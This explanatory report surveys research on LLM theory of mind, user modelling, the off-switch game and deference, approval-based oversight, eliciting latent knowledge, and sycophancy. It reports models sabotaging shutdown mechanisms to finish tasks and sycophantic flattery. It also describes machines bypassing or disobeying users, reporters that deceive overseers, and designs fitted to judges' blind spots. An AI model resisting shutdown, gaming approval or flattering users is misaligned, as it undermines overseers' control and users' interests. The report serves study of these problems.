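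Reasoning models do much better than others at mathematics and programming, but they have not consistently done better on tests of how well they model people. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four others from the same families. The reasoning models scored higher in every comparison on ToMBench but lower in every comparison on ToMATO, which asks about the thoughts of characters in a conversation. Results on Hi-ToM were mixed. OpenAI's o3 scored 74.7 per cent against 60.7 for GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.9 per cent against 69.4 for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first.

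More reasoning even seemed to lower scores on Hi-ToM. When Gong and colleagues raised o3's reasoning effort from lowest to highest, its score fell from 83.8 to 69.3 per cent. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 48.1 per cent when it could reason freely, but 70.6 per cent when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs read and write) and made it answer. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation can lead a model away from a correct first impression.

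The limit on response length may explain part of this. Wherever they could, Gong and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens, which is very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on Hi-ToM cluster at that length. A model that reached the limit before answering would presumably be marked wrong, and forcing it to answer sooner would recover some of the lost marks.

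Removing the list of possible answers also changed the scores. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 54.9 to 69.1 per cent, while Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off fell from 55.7 to 51.0 per cent. When given the list, DeepSeek-R1 tended to go through it for reasons to pick one of the containers instead of following the story. Changing the format of a test can therefore affect scores as much as changing the model.

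Newer models can answer every Hi-ToM question correctly when given a procedure to follow. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) introduces RecToM, a method that builds up one character's view inside another's. With RecToM, GPT-5.4 made no errors at any depth or level of reasoning effort. Gemini 3 also answered the simpler questions perfectly, and was only slightly less accurate on the deeper ones when it reasoned less. Because both models used RecToM, these scores don't show how either would perform unaided in a conversation.

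### Stating an inference and using it

A friend who knows that the freelancer has the deadline wrong will tell her the right date, even if nobody asks what she believes. Most of the tests above measure only whether a system can say what a person believes. Researchers call this ability literal theory of mind, and they call the ability to act on the answer functional theory of mind.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested both with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary knows about the mould, then whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and finally, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers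 for five of the 21 models tested, including GPT-5, which they added after the first version of the paper.

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

A score of 15 per cent is far worse than guessing, so GPT-4o was repeatedly making the same mistake of judging people as if they knew what the reader knows. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it listed the snake as a reason for the neighbour to be careful and gave the same wrong answer.

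Often the model made the right inference but did not use it. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the character knew, its score rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent for predicting behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent for judging it. The reminder helped GPT-4o less, leaving it at 42.2 per cent on judgements. The judgement question is somewhat ambiguous because it does not specify that Mary's choice should be reasonable given what she knew, so a model could be judging the purchase by how it turned out. However, Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently, and the question about what Mary will do does not have this ambiguity.

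This distinction also helps explain a gloomier result. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, wanted to know whether models might be able to deceive the people overseeing them, which would require tracking what those people know. They tested eleven small models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI, released between July 2023 and October 2024, and measured how much probability each gave to the correct one of two answers. The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant raised Llama-3-8B's score on plain reading comprehension from 0.56 to 0.85, but lowered its score on stories about deceived customers from 0.36 to 0.20. All five models tested before and after this training improved on reading comprehension and got worse on the stories.

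Aoshima and Akiyama conclude that models' reading comprehension has improved without comparable growth in theory of mind. But they took their false-belief items from SimpleToM's questions about what a character will do next, so the models may have been able to state what the character believed even when they failed to use it to predict the character's action. Later Mistral models were an exception, doing better than earlier ones on these items. The models tested were also small and old, which makes them a poor guide to the most capable systems available.

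### Acting with a partner

In story-based tests, a system only observes, but in a word game from *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, it has to take part. Two copies of a model must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. For example, one copy might play a baker and the other a fisherman, with the words "flour", "net", "scales" and "time". If each knows the other's job, both should pick "scales", which fits both jobs. If only the baker knows the other's job, both should pick "net", because the fisherman has no reason to think of baking and knows that the baker can work this out. If neither knows the other's job, "time" is the best choice because it does not depend on either job.

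Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two versions. Most of the other thirteen models made it in only about 20 to 30 per cent of games in the second version, usually because the player who knew more failed to account for what the other did not know. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled in the third version unless instructed to consider what its partner knew. But the game used only ten sets of words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written them, so it may have had an advantage in guessing which word was supposed to fit. Most of its rivals were also much smaller, so the game is weak evidence of how frontier models from other developers would do.

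Juneja, Lu and colleagues set a harder problem in *EnactToM* (2026). Several AI agents share a simulated house, but each can enter only some of the rooms, knows things the others don't, and can send few messages. In one task, an agent knows which cabinet an object should go on, but tells its partners only after they have used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. To make sure such failures came from poor coordination, Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that the agents could complete when they all knew everything.

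On the hard set of tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, and the average success rate for a single attempt was about 5 per cent. But when the researchers asked the agents at the end of each attempt what their partners knew, the agents answered correctly 45 per cent of the time. Of 40 failures the researchers examined by hand, 37 came from mistakes such as withholding a fact that a partner needed or giving a partner a job in a room it couldn't enter.

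The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Juneja and colleagues produced the hard set by giving a task-writing program examples that were mostly tasks current models had failed. On their standard set, which drew on somewhat fewer failures, Gemini-Pro completed 39.2 per cent of attempts and answered 27.5 per cent of the questions about its partners correctly, so it acted better than it answered. All seven models also did better on the hard set's questions than on the standard set's. A model can fail to act on what it can state about its partners, but these figures do not show that acting is always the weaker skill.

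### From a story to a real person

Aoshima and Akiyama warn that success at reading about people does not necessarily carry over to dealing with them, partly because a system in a conversation may lack facts that a story provides. A story would include the fact that the freelancer thinks her return is due a month later than it is. In a real conversation, she might never mention the date, and the system would have to detect that something was missing.

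Test questions also have an official answer, which is missing when a system interprets a real person. One ToMBench item describes two girls, Xiao Hong and Xiao Fang, watching other children play, and asks why Xiao Hong smiles at her friend. The options include that she has remembered a joke and that she is suggesting they make new friends. When Gong and colleagues had models reason about such questions before seeing the options, the models often arrived at an explanation that wasn't on the list, as anybody might. A high score shows that a system can pick the explanation the test writers had in mind, but a system could do that well and still misread a particular user most of the time.

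A system with a low score may still be able to influence people. A chatbot could learn which tone makes people agree without representing what any of them believes. Researchers have to measure influence separately, as they do with the persuasion test MindGames.

### Do users get more done?

The benefit to users also needs its own measurements. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent, an LLM system that edits and runs software for its user, with a second agent that models the user. The second agent keeps records of past sessions, an analysis of each one, and an overall profile of the user's preferences and ways of working. If the user asks for a program to collect data from websites, the second agent can look up which tools she has preferred before and tell the coding agent.

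They tried this on 500 real software problems, reworded to make the requests vague. GPT-5 played the users, and they used each problem's original tests to check whether the agent had solved it. In the version of the experiment with no past sessions to learn from, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 solved 51.9 per cent of the problems alone and 63.4 per cent with the user-modelling partner. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had already shown that agents do better with vague requests when they can interact with the user. Here the agent could ask questions with or without the partner, so the partner must have added something beyond the ability to ask.

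The gain was much larger when the user's history was available. For this version, Zhou and colleagues built fifteen user profiles from 453 real sessions with developers and gave each a record of twenty past sessions. Some of the simulated users would answer only one question and grew annoyed if asked more. The agent solved 18.1 per cent of the problems alone and 59.7 per cent with the partner. The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 13.5 and 57.4 per cent, but the gap is similar.

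Much of that gap could come from having the history, which the lone agent never saw. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested a third agent that could search the raw records itself. It did worse than the agent with the partner on every LLM they tried, and on Claude 3.7 Sonnet the search lowered the success rate from 18.7 to 14.4 per cent. They think the agent had trouble handling the code and the user's history together. These results suggest that turning records into a picture of the user matters, but the partner always ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so its newer LLM may also have helped when the coding agent ran on Claude 3.7. In a smaller test, a partner running on the lightweight GPT-5 nano brought the success rate to 38 per cent for about two cents a session.

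The simulated users also gave higher ratings with the partner, averaging 3.62 out of 5 on Claude Sonnet 4, up from 2.57. But they gave high ratings to failed work more often too, in 21.5 per cent of cases compared with 8.8 per cent without the partner. Zhou and colleagues read 44 of these cases and concluded that the simulated users were rewarding careful work and clear communication, and had not been misled. Even so, a designer who looked only at the ratings would have overestimated how much the partner helped. Zhou and colleagues also accept that simulated users tend to know too much and cooperate too readily.

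They then gave the system to 17 professional developers, who used it in their own work for three weeks. Over 209 sessions, it made 174 suggestions about what the developer wanted. The developers accepted 74.1 per cent of these unchanged and another 12.1 per cent after changing them. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers did not collect the code for privacy reasons, so it cannot show whether anybody worked faster or better, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it does. The system did noticeably worse when requests were extremely vague. In a sample of 50 suggestions, its confidence was typically 90 to 95 per cent for the successful ones and often lower, at around 70 per cent, for the failures. If that difference holds up with more users, an assistant could use it to decide when to ask instead of guessing.

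## Why a machine that knows us better may defer to us less

An assistant that asks when it is unsure and acts when it is sure will ask less often as it gets to know its user. Most people would welcome fewer questions about tax forms, but they might still want the assistant to ask about whether it should be switched off.

Nearly any goal gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown, even without a built-in fear of death, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small mathematical model to examine when a machine would also have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

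### The off-switch game

The game has one human and one robot, and the robot moves first. It is considering an action that is worth U to the human. It can take the action without asking her, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let her either allow it or press the off switch. As in the assistance game, the robot tries to maximise what is good for her. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U's possible values.

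A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Letting her decide is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), the larger of U and zero. Without her, the robot can do no better than act if U is positive on average and switch itself off if it isn't. The gain from deferring is the difference between the two:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. It shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes certain.

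All this depends on the robot treating her decision as evidence about U. If it modeled the switch as going off at random, it would never have a positive reason to wait. Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to adjust a machine's goals so that it would accept shutdown, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

Suppose the freelancer's assistant has her tax return ready to submit. She may have expenses she has not mentioned, so the assistant is unsure how much submitting is worth to her. Its estimate is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation that measures its uncertainty. The numbers in this table were invented for this report as an illustration.

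| Standard deviation | Chance that submitting harms her | Gain from asking if she never errs | Gain if she errs 5% of the time | Error rate above which asking no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 0.31 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | 0.025 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | −0.05 | 0.4% |

The best-informed assistant stops deferring to a user who is right 95 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it expects her to intervene in about 7 per cent of cases, and more than two thirds of those interventions would be mistakes, because she has so few harmful submissions to catch. With a standard deviation of 2, only about one intervention in ten would be a mistake, even though her judgement is equally good in both cases.

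Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of error, in which people go wrong mostly when little is at stake. For a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that the gain from deferring is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises as U rises. A correction is any case where she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because she is more likely to stop bad actions than good ones, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. As σ falls to zero, the first term disappears. The second remains unless she never makes a mistake, so a robot that is certain about U defers only to a perfectly rational human.

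Sometimes a machine should refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But in the model, the machine judges whether a person is, like the toddler, unfit to switch it off.

### The price of keeping a machine unsure

A designer could try to keep a robot deferential by making it less sure than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who builds robots for customers with varying preferences. Each robot gets a noisy signal of what its customer wants, and the designer can make the robot give that signal less weight. Doing so strengthened the robot's incentive to defer, but beyond a certain point it made the robot less useful. The robots were most valuable when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduced their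 value more when they had more actions to choose from, so the method may work worst for the most versatile machines.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, describe the result as a "fine balance" between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. A robot that is too certain won't listen to people who make mistakes, and one that is too uncertain keeps asking and gets little done. They also removed the assumptions that beliefs follow a bell curve and that errors follow one particular formula. In their version, the robot's choice depends on only five numbers:

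- the probability that the action is good for her;
- how good it is on average if it is good;
- how bad it is on average if it is bad;
- how often she decides correctly about good actions;
- how often she decides correctly about bad ones.

A robot inclined to act should compare the harm its supervisor would prevent with the good she would block. Suppose she approves half of all harmful actions but never blocks a good one. If asking has no downside, the robot always gains by consulting her, even though she lets half the harm through. But the robot may not defer to a supervisor who stops every harmful action and also blocks some good ones. A machine's willingness to defer is therefore poor evidence that its oversight is good.

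However, asking usually takes some time or effort. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add a penalty for each message between human and robot. They prove that, with this penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. In the tax example, a penalty of 0.01 per question would outweigh the best-informed assistant's gain of 0.004 from asking. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise a machine for asking.

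Their version also includes learning, which the original game leaves out. The human first sends the robot a set of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto, and the robot estimates her tastes from them. In 1,000 simulations, each with thirty error-prone choices, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues liken this robot to one that uses an ordinary neural network, and they recommend methods that keep track of how wrong an estimate might be.

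The proof applies even if the robot's certainty is unjustified, so misplaced confidence also reduces deference. The assistant that misread the freelancer's goal because of a web page's layout would have no more reason to consult her than one that had understood it.

A person can also look more error-prone than she is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a later paper by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, considers people who have to choose between options they cannot rank. The freelancer might want both a lower tax bill and less paperwork, without knowing how much of one she would give up for the other. If she has to pick, she may choose the lower bill on Monday and less paperwork on Friday. A robot that assumes she has one fixed ranking will take the reversal for a mistake, and in the off-switch game apparent mistakes weaken its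 reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want machines to let people leave options unranked. They note that developers commonly train LLMs on forced choices between two answers.

### Should robots be obedient?

In the off-switch game, the robot's beliefs are given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how a robot's obedience changes as it learns from the orders it receives. At each step, the human orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The value of an action depends on its features, such as price and speed, and on how much weight the human gives each one. Only the human knows these weights.

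"Should Robots Be Obedient?" compares a robot that always obeys a person with one that treats each order as evidence of what the person wants, then takes the action that looks best on its current estimate. The paper proves that if the second robot's model of the person is correct, it never does worse on average than the obedient robot, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. The second robot can always carry out the order, so it departs from the order only when it expects to do better.

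A robot can gain this advantage only by disobeying. If a user orders the best available action 70 per cent of the time, a robot that has learned her preferences perfectly will obey her 70 per cent of the time. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the robot's obedience fell over time as its advantage grew. Robots serving more error-prone people eventually gained more from disobeying, though they took longer to learn because the orders revealed less about those people's preferences.

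The result can reverse when the model is wrong. Suppose a user can take one of three trains. One is fast and cheap, one is slow and expensive, and the third is exactly halfway between them in speed and price. She orders the third because it runs along the coast. The robot's model includes price and speed but not scenery. No weighting of price and speed makes the third train the best choice, so the robot disobeys her very first order and books another train.

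In the simulations, robots whose models left out features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but they still did better than the robot that always obeyed. More modelling can therefore make a robot more or less obedient. A robot will obey a person more if it allows for more things she might care about, but less as it works out how much she cares about each.

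Milli and colleagues also found that a cruder robot was safer than the theoretically best one. The cruder robot looks for the preferences that make a person's orders most likely and ignores any prior expectations about her. Unlike the theoretically best robot, it reliably obeys her first order whenever any robot that acts on estimated preferences would, and it reliably behaves the same way even if it is wrong about how error-prone she is.

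They used the crude robot's early obedience to build a safeguard. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether its model could have led it to choose the same action. If the model often fails this check, it is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than an unguarded one when features were missing from the model and just as well when none were. However, the check only catches orders that the model can't explain. It would not have helped the assistant that the web page misled, because the model could explain the freelancer's clicks as a wish to complete the return herself.

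Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. That seems right for any machine whose model of people nobody has been able to check, since the proof in favour of disobedience assumes the model is correct.

### When each side knows something the other does not

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human knows how good the proposed action is. In practice, the machine may know things about the action that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can then be worthwhile for the machine to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

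In their example, an assistant writes code to delete some files from a user's computer. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether its code is in the old or the modern style. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

| | Old-style code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
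| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which kind of code it has written. She should refuse on version 1.0, because +3 and −5 average to less than zero, and agree on version 2.0. That plan is worth 1 on average. The assistant can raise the average to 1.75 by running old-style code without asking and asking only about modern code, because the user then knows that any code it asks about is modern. But the assistant will sometimes run old-style code on version 2.0, which she would have stopped if she had known.

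Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the example, the system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. On 1.0, running type A is worth +1 and type B −5. On 1.1 they are worth −2 and +3, and on 2.0 both are worth +3. If the user can see only the first digit of the version, the assistant does best by always asking, which is worth 1 on average. If she can see the whole number, always asking is worth about 1.17, but running type A unasked and asking only about type B is worth about 1.33. Once she can tell 1.0 from 1.1, knowing the type of code also helps her, and the assistant can tell her the type only by saving its questions for type B.

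Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less, and so can letting it send the user more messages, if the messages can't convey everything it knows. Better information never lowers the value of the best joint plan, but that plan may then involve more or less deference. The direction is predictable only at two extremes. The assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that she knows or she can tell it everything. A sufficiently complete profile of the freelancer would bring her assistant close to never needing to defer.

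Garber and colleagues prove that such cases exist but leave open how often they arise outside small invented games. In each case, the plan with less deference also serves the user better, as measured by the model's payoff. But they warn that a single payoff may not capture everything people want, and the payoffs here give no separate weight to the user keeping control. The proofs also assume a single round in which asking carries no penalty and the machine and the user want the same thing.

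### What happens when the uncertainty runs out

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that uncertainty about its goal can keep a machine under control for long. His *Problem of fully updated deference* describes people telling a machine to let them shut it down because they know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't. A machine that accepted this could do better by observing them to learn what they know, after which it would have no further reason to defer.

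Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from what the human does with the switch. They noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself whether to act.

The objection is more serious if the machine is uncertain about the wrong things. *Moral uncertainty*, a companion article, describes an agent that values eating cake at €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at €10 if he did not. The agent will study history to find out how much it likes cake. Nobody can persuade it that the value of cake has nothing to do with Kennedy, because it never considered that possibility. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) makes the same point with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips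 in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only what the colour is. It could learn about colours from people, but their horror at the paperclips would not change its plan, because it has no uncertainty about whether to make them.

A machine that has correctly learned what people want arguably no longer needs an off switch. In Milli and colleagues' model, a robot that has finished learning disobeys only bad orders. This argument works if the truth about what people want was among the possibilities the machine started with, but in the paperclip example it was not. *Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment* disputes the worked example behind Yudkowsky's objection, but it does not defend the approach as a whole, which it says may have other difficulties that nobody can resolve.

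People may also continue to have information that the machine lacks, and their preferences may change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that even a robot that knows someone's preferences perfectly can make a disastrous choice because it lacks a fact that she has. However well the assistant knows the freelancer, she may have received a letter that morning that it hasn't seen. But that possibility only gives the machine a reason to find out about the letter, and if it can read her post, it doesn't need to leave her the off switch.

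Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone can't separate a person's wants from her mistakes. A machine that took every possible explanation of her behaviour seriously would always be uncertain about what she wants, but it would also be useless. To avoid this, designers build in assumptions, and the machine can become confident without having tested those assumptions. A machine that stops learning too early is therefore a more immediate worry than one that has learned everything.

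Some researchers would base deference on fixed priorities rather than uncertainty. According to Benavoli and colleagues, Thornley proved that a machine which prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, while one that prefers the button pressed will try to get somebody to press it. He also proved that a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Benavoli and colleagues propose to give the shutdown instruction absolute priority. The machine would compare its options by whether they respect the instruction and consider how well they do the task only to break ties, so no amount of success at the task could make up for evading shutdown.

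Such a machine would defer no matter how well it knew its user. Benavoli and colleagues admit that this priority would be hard to learn from data about people's preferences, so a designer might have to impose it. The machine would also lose the flexibility that made the off-switch game attractive, since a car built this way would obey the toddler and stop unless its designers had decided in advance whose instructions count.

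### Do these models describe language models?

The robots in these papers calculate the expected value of each option and choose the option with the highest. LLM developers don't program in a value U, a probability distribution over U, or a step that compares asking with acting. So the theorems don't guarantee that an LLM will defer when it is unsure what a user wants, or predict that it will stop deferring once it knows the user well.

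An LLM agent still has to choose whether to leave a decision to a human, for example when it is about to delete a user's files. Wängberg and colleagues stress that the game describes any situation in which an agent has that choice. Developers can use models of the game to work out when the agent should ask, however the LLM works internally. For instance, they could set a rule outside the LLM that requires approval for any action that might do serious harm.

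The warning about machines that keep only a single best estimate applies more directly to reward models, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers and then use to score an LLM's answers during further training. A typical reward model gives each answer one score, with no indication of how uncertain that score is. But the reward model does not determine whether the finished assistant asks a question, so the robot that never deferred in 1,000 simulations is weak evidence about how an LLM trained with such scores will behave.

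Shutdown experiments give more direct evidence of how LLMs behave, though not of why. Benavoli and colleagues describe tests in which Schlatter and colleagues gave LLMs a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

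Benavoli and colleagues interpret this as the expected behaviour of a machine that maximises value, since evading shutdown lets it complete its task. However, developers usually intend the system prompt to take precedence over other instructions, so a machine weighing what people want should have deferred more when the instruction appeared there. Habits from training could explain the behaviour equally well. The tests also did not vary how much information the models had about the person giving the instructions. To test whether having more information about a user makes an LLM defer less, researchers could give the same model more or less of her history and count how often it overrides her.

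## Why human approval proves less when the machine models its judges

In the off-switch game, the person holding the switch can tell whether the machine's plan is good for her. Real overseers have to judge a plan from what the machine shows them, which may include forecasts and arguments the machine wrote. If the machine has learned what people approve of, it can tailor this material to them, which makes their approval weaker evidence that the plan is good.

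Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in 2019 using an AI system that designs the public transport for a new city. Its engineers are not sure it is safe, so they run it on invented data about ordinary cities, then outlandish ones. Each time, the design looks sensible and comes with supporting figures and reasons. The engineers have to decide whether that is enough to start building.

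What people approve of after a limited look can differ from what they would want on reflection. A machine that learns from people's verdicts learns what they approve of. If it then searches for a transport system design that will win approval, it will find one that is partly good and partly fitted to its judges. These qualities mostly coincide, but where they differ, the engineers are using human judgement to check a design the machine has already fitted to that judgement. For example, if reviewers look closely at journey times but barely consider how a station would empty in a fire, a design could gain approval by saving money on exits.

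A system that knew only about trains, tunnels and timetables might also produce a bad design that looked good, but it could not aim at the judges' blind spots. Kumar and Garrabrant call a check on such a system an independent audit, meaning that the system has not been fitted to the audit's verdict. They compare the problem to an exam. If a student studied only past papers instead of the subject, her score shows how well she passes exams rather than how well she knows the subject.

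This can happen without the machine intending to deceive anyone, because a search for whatever people approve of will find their blind spots even if it isn't looking for them. A machine that had correctly learned that people prefer not to be fooled would not exploit those blind spots. But engineers who relied on this would be assuming the kind of thing they wanted the audit to establish. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude, partly for other reasons, that researchers should put more work into systems that do not model people.

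### What an approval is worth

Suppose half of the designs a machine produces are good, and its judges approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, they approve 450 good ones and 50 bad ones. An approved design therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being good.

Now suppose the machine gets a model of its judges. It explains its good designs better, so the judges approve 95 per cent of those. It also learns which flaws they overlook, so they approve 60 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, half of them good, the judges now approve 475 good ones and 300 bad ones. Approvals have risen from 50 to 78 per cent of all designs, but only 61 per cent of the approved designs are good. Anyone who counted approvals would think the machine had improved greatly, although it makes as many good designs as before.

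The judges' approval is now weaker evidence that a design is good, because good designs used to get it nine times as often as bad ones and now get it only 1.6 times as often. A model of people might also help the machine produce better designs, for instance by predicting how passengers will move through a station. But the machine would have to get 85 per cent of its designs right before anybody checked them for an approved design to have a 90 per cent chance of being good again. The city might be happy with such a machine, but safety would then depend almost entirely on the machine's own reliability. The judges' approval would raise the engineers' confidence in a design only from 85 to 90 per cent, whereas it used to raise it from 50 to 90 per cent.

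### Reporting the truth or reporting what people would conclude

Engineers could ask the machine whether its design has a hidden flaw. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training it to answer such questions may not produce honest answers. The paper describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best. Some sequences get a good rating by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera.

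To predict what a tampered camera will show, the system must in some sense contain the information that somebody will tamper with it. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second part, the reporter, which has access to the prediction system's internal workings and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they can be sure of the answer.

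"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two reporters that such training could produce. The direct translator puts the prediction system's information into human terms. The human simulator answers with what it predicts a person watching the video would conclude.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
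| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a false picture that nobody could detect | No | Yes |

The two reporters answer differently only in the last case, and people cannot use that case for training because they would get the answer wrong themselves. On every scene people can judge correctly, the reporters give the same answers and earn the same score. If people make mistakes in the training examples, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

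Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the same problem in a chatbot that gives whatever answer its questioner is most likely to believe. It says yes when asked whether it is now completely honest. When the questioner asks for an important insight, the chatbot delights the questioner by blaming all problems on a group the questioner already dislikes.

Better training examples help, but Christiano and colleagues found a way for each improvement to fail. One person could operate the vault and try to fool the others, then supply the true answers. This would catch a reporter that simulated an ordinary observer, but not one that simulated an observer careful enough to check for every trick a human operator might think of. That reporter would still miss tampering based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but training the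 assistants to explain everything the prediction system has learned might take far more computing power than training the system itself.

Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers, like an honest reporter's, are hard to predict or depend closely on the prediction system's state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a human simulator uses that internal state to pick at random among the stories a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers would vary as required without being more honest.

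Christiano and colleagues want methods that will work however capable AI systems become, so they reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that training on questions people can judge does not guarantee honest answers, but they don't show how often the answers would be dishonest. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and that direct translation may be the most natural way for a system to answer. Even so, the engineers couldn't tell which reporter they had from any number of correct answers to easy questions.

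### What training on approval does to language models

Researchers can look for this problem in existing systems by testing for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in all five leading AI assistants they tested. According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), they also found that people comparing answers tended to favour those that matched a user's views over accurate ones. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

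Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically how a small bias in people's ratings can grow during training. They assume an idealised process in which reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the probability of each answer by this rule:

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(k × reward)

The reward is the reward model's score for the answer, and k measures how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the freelancer from the earlier examples mentions her wrong tax deadline, and before this training the LLM agrees with her 20 per cent of the time and otherwise corrects her. If the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction, the LLM will agree with her 40 per cent of the time when k is 1, and 83 per cent when k is 3. If correction scores one point higher instead, a k of 3 reduces agreement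 to about 1 per cent. The same training can therefore greatly reduce sycophancy or make it much worse, depending on which answer the reward model scores higher.

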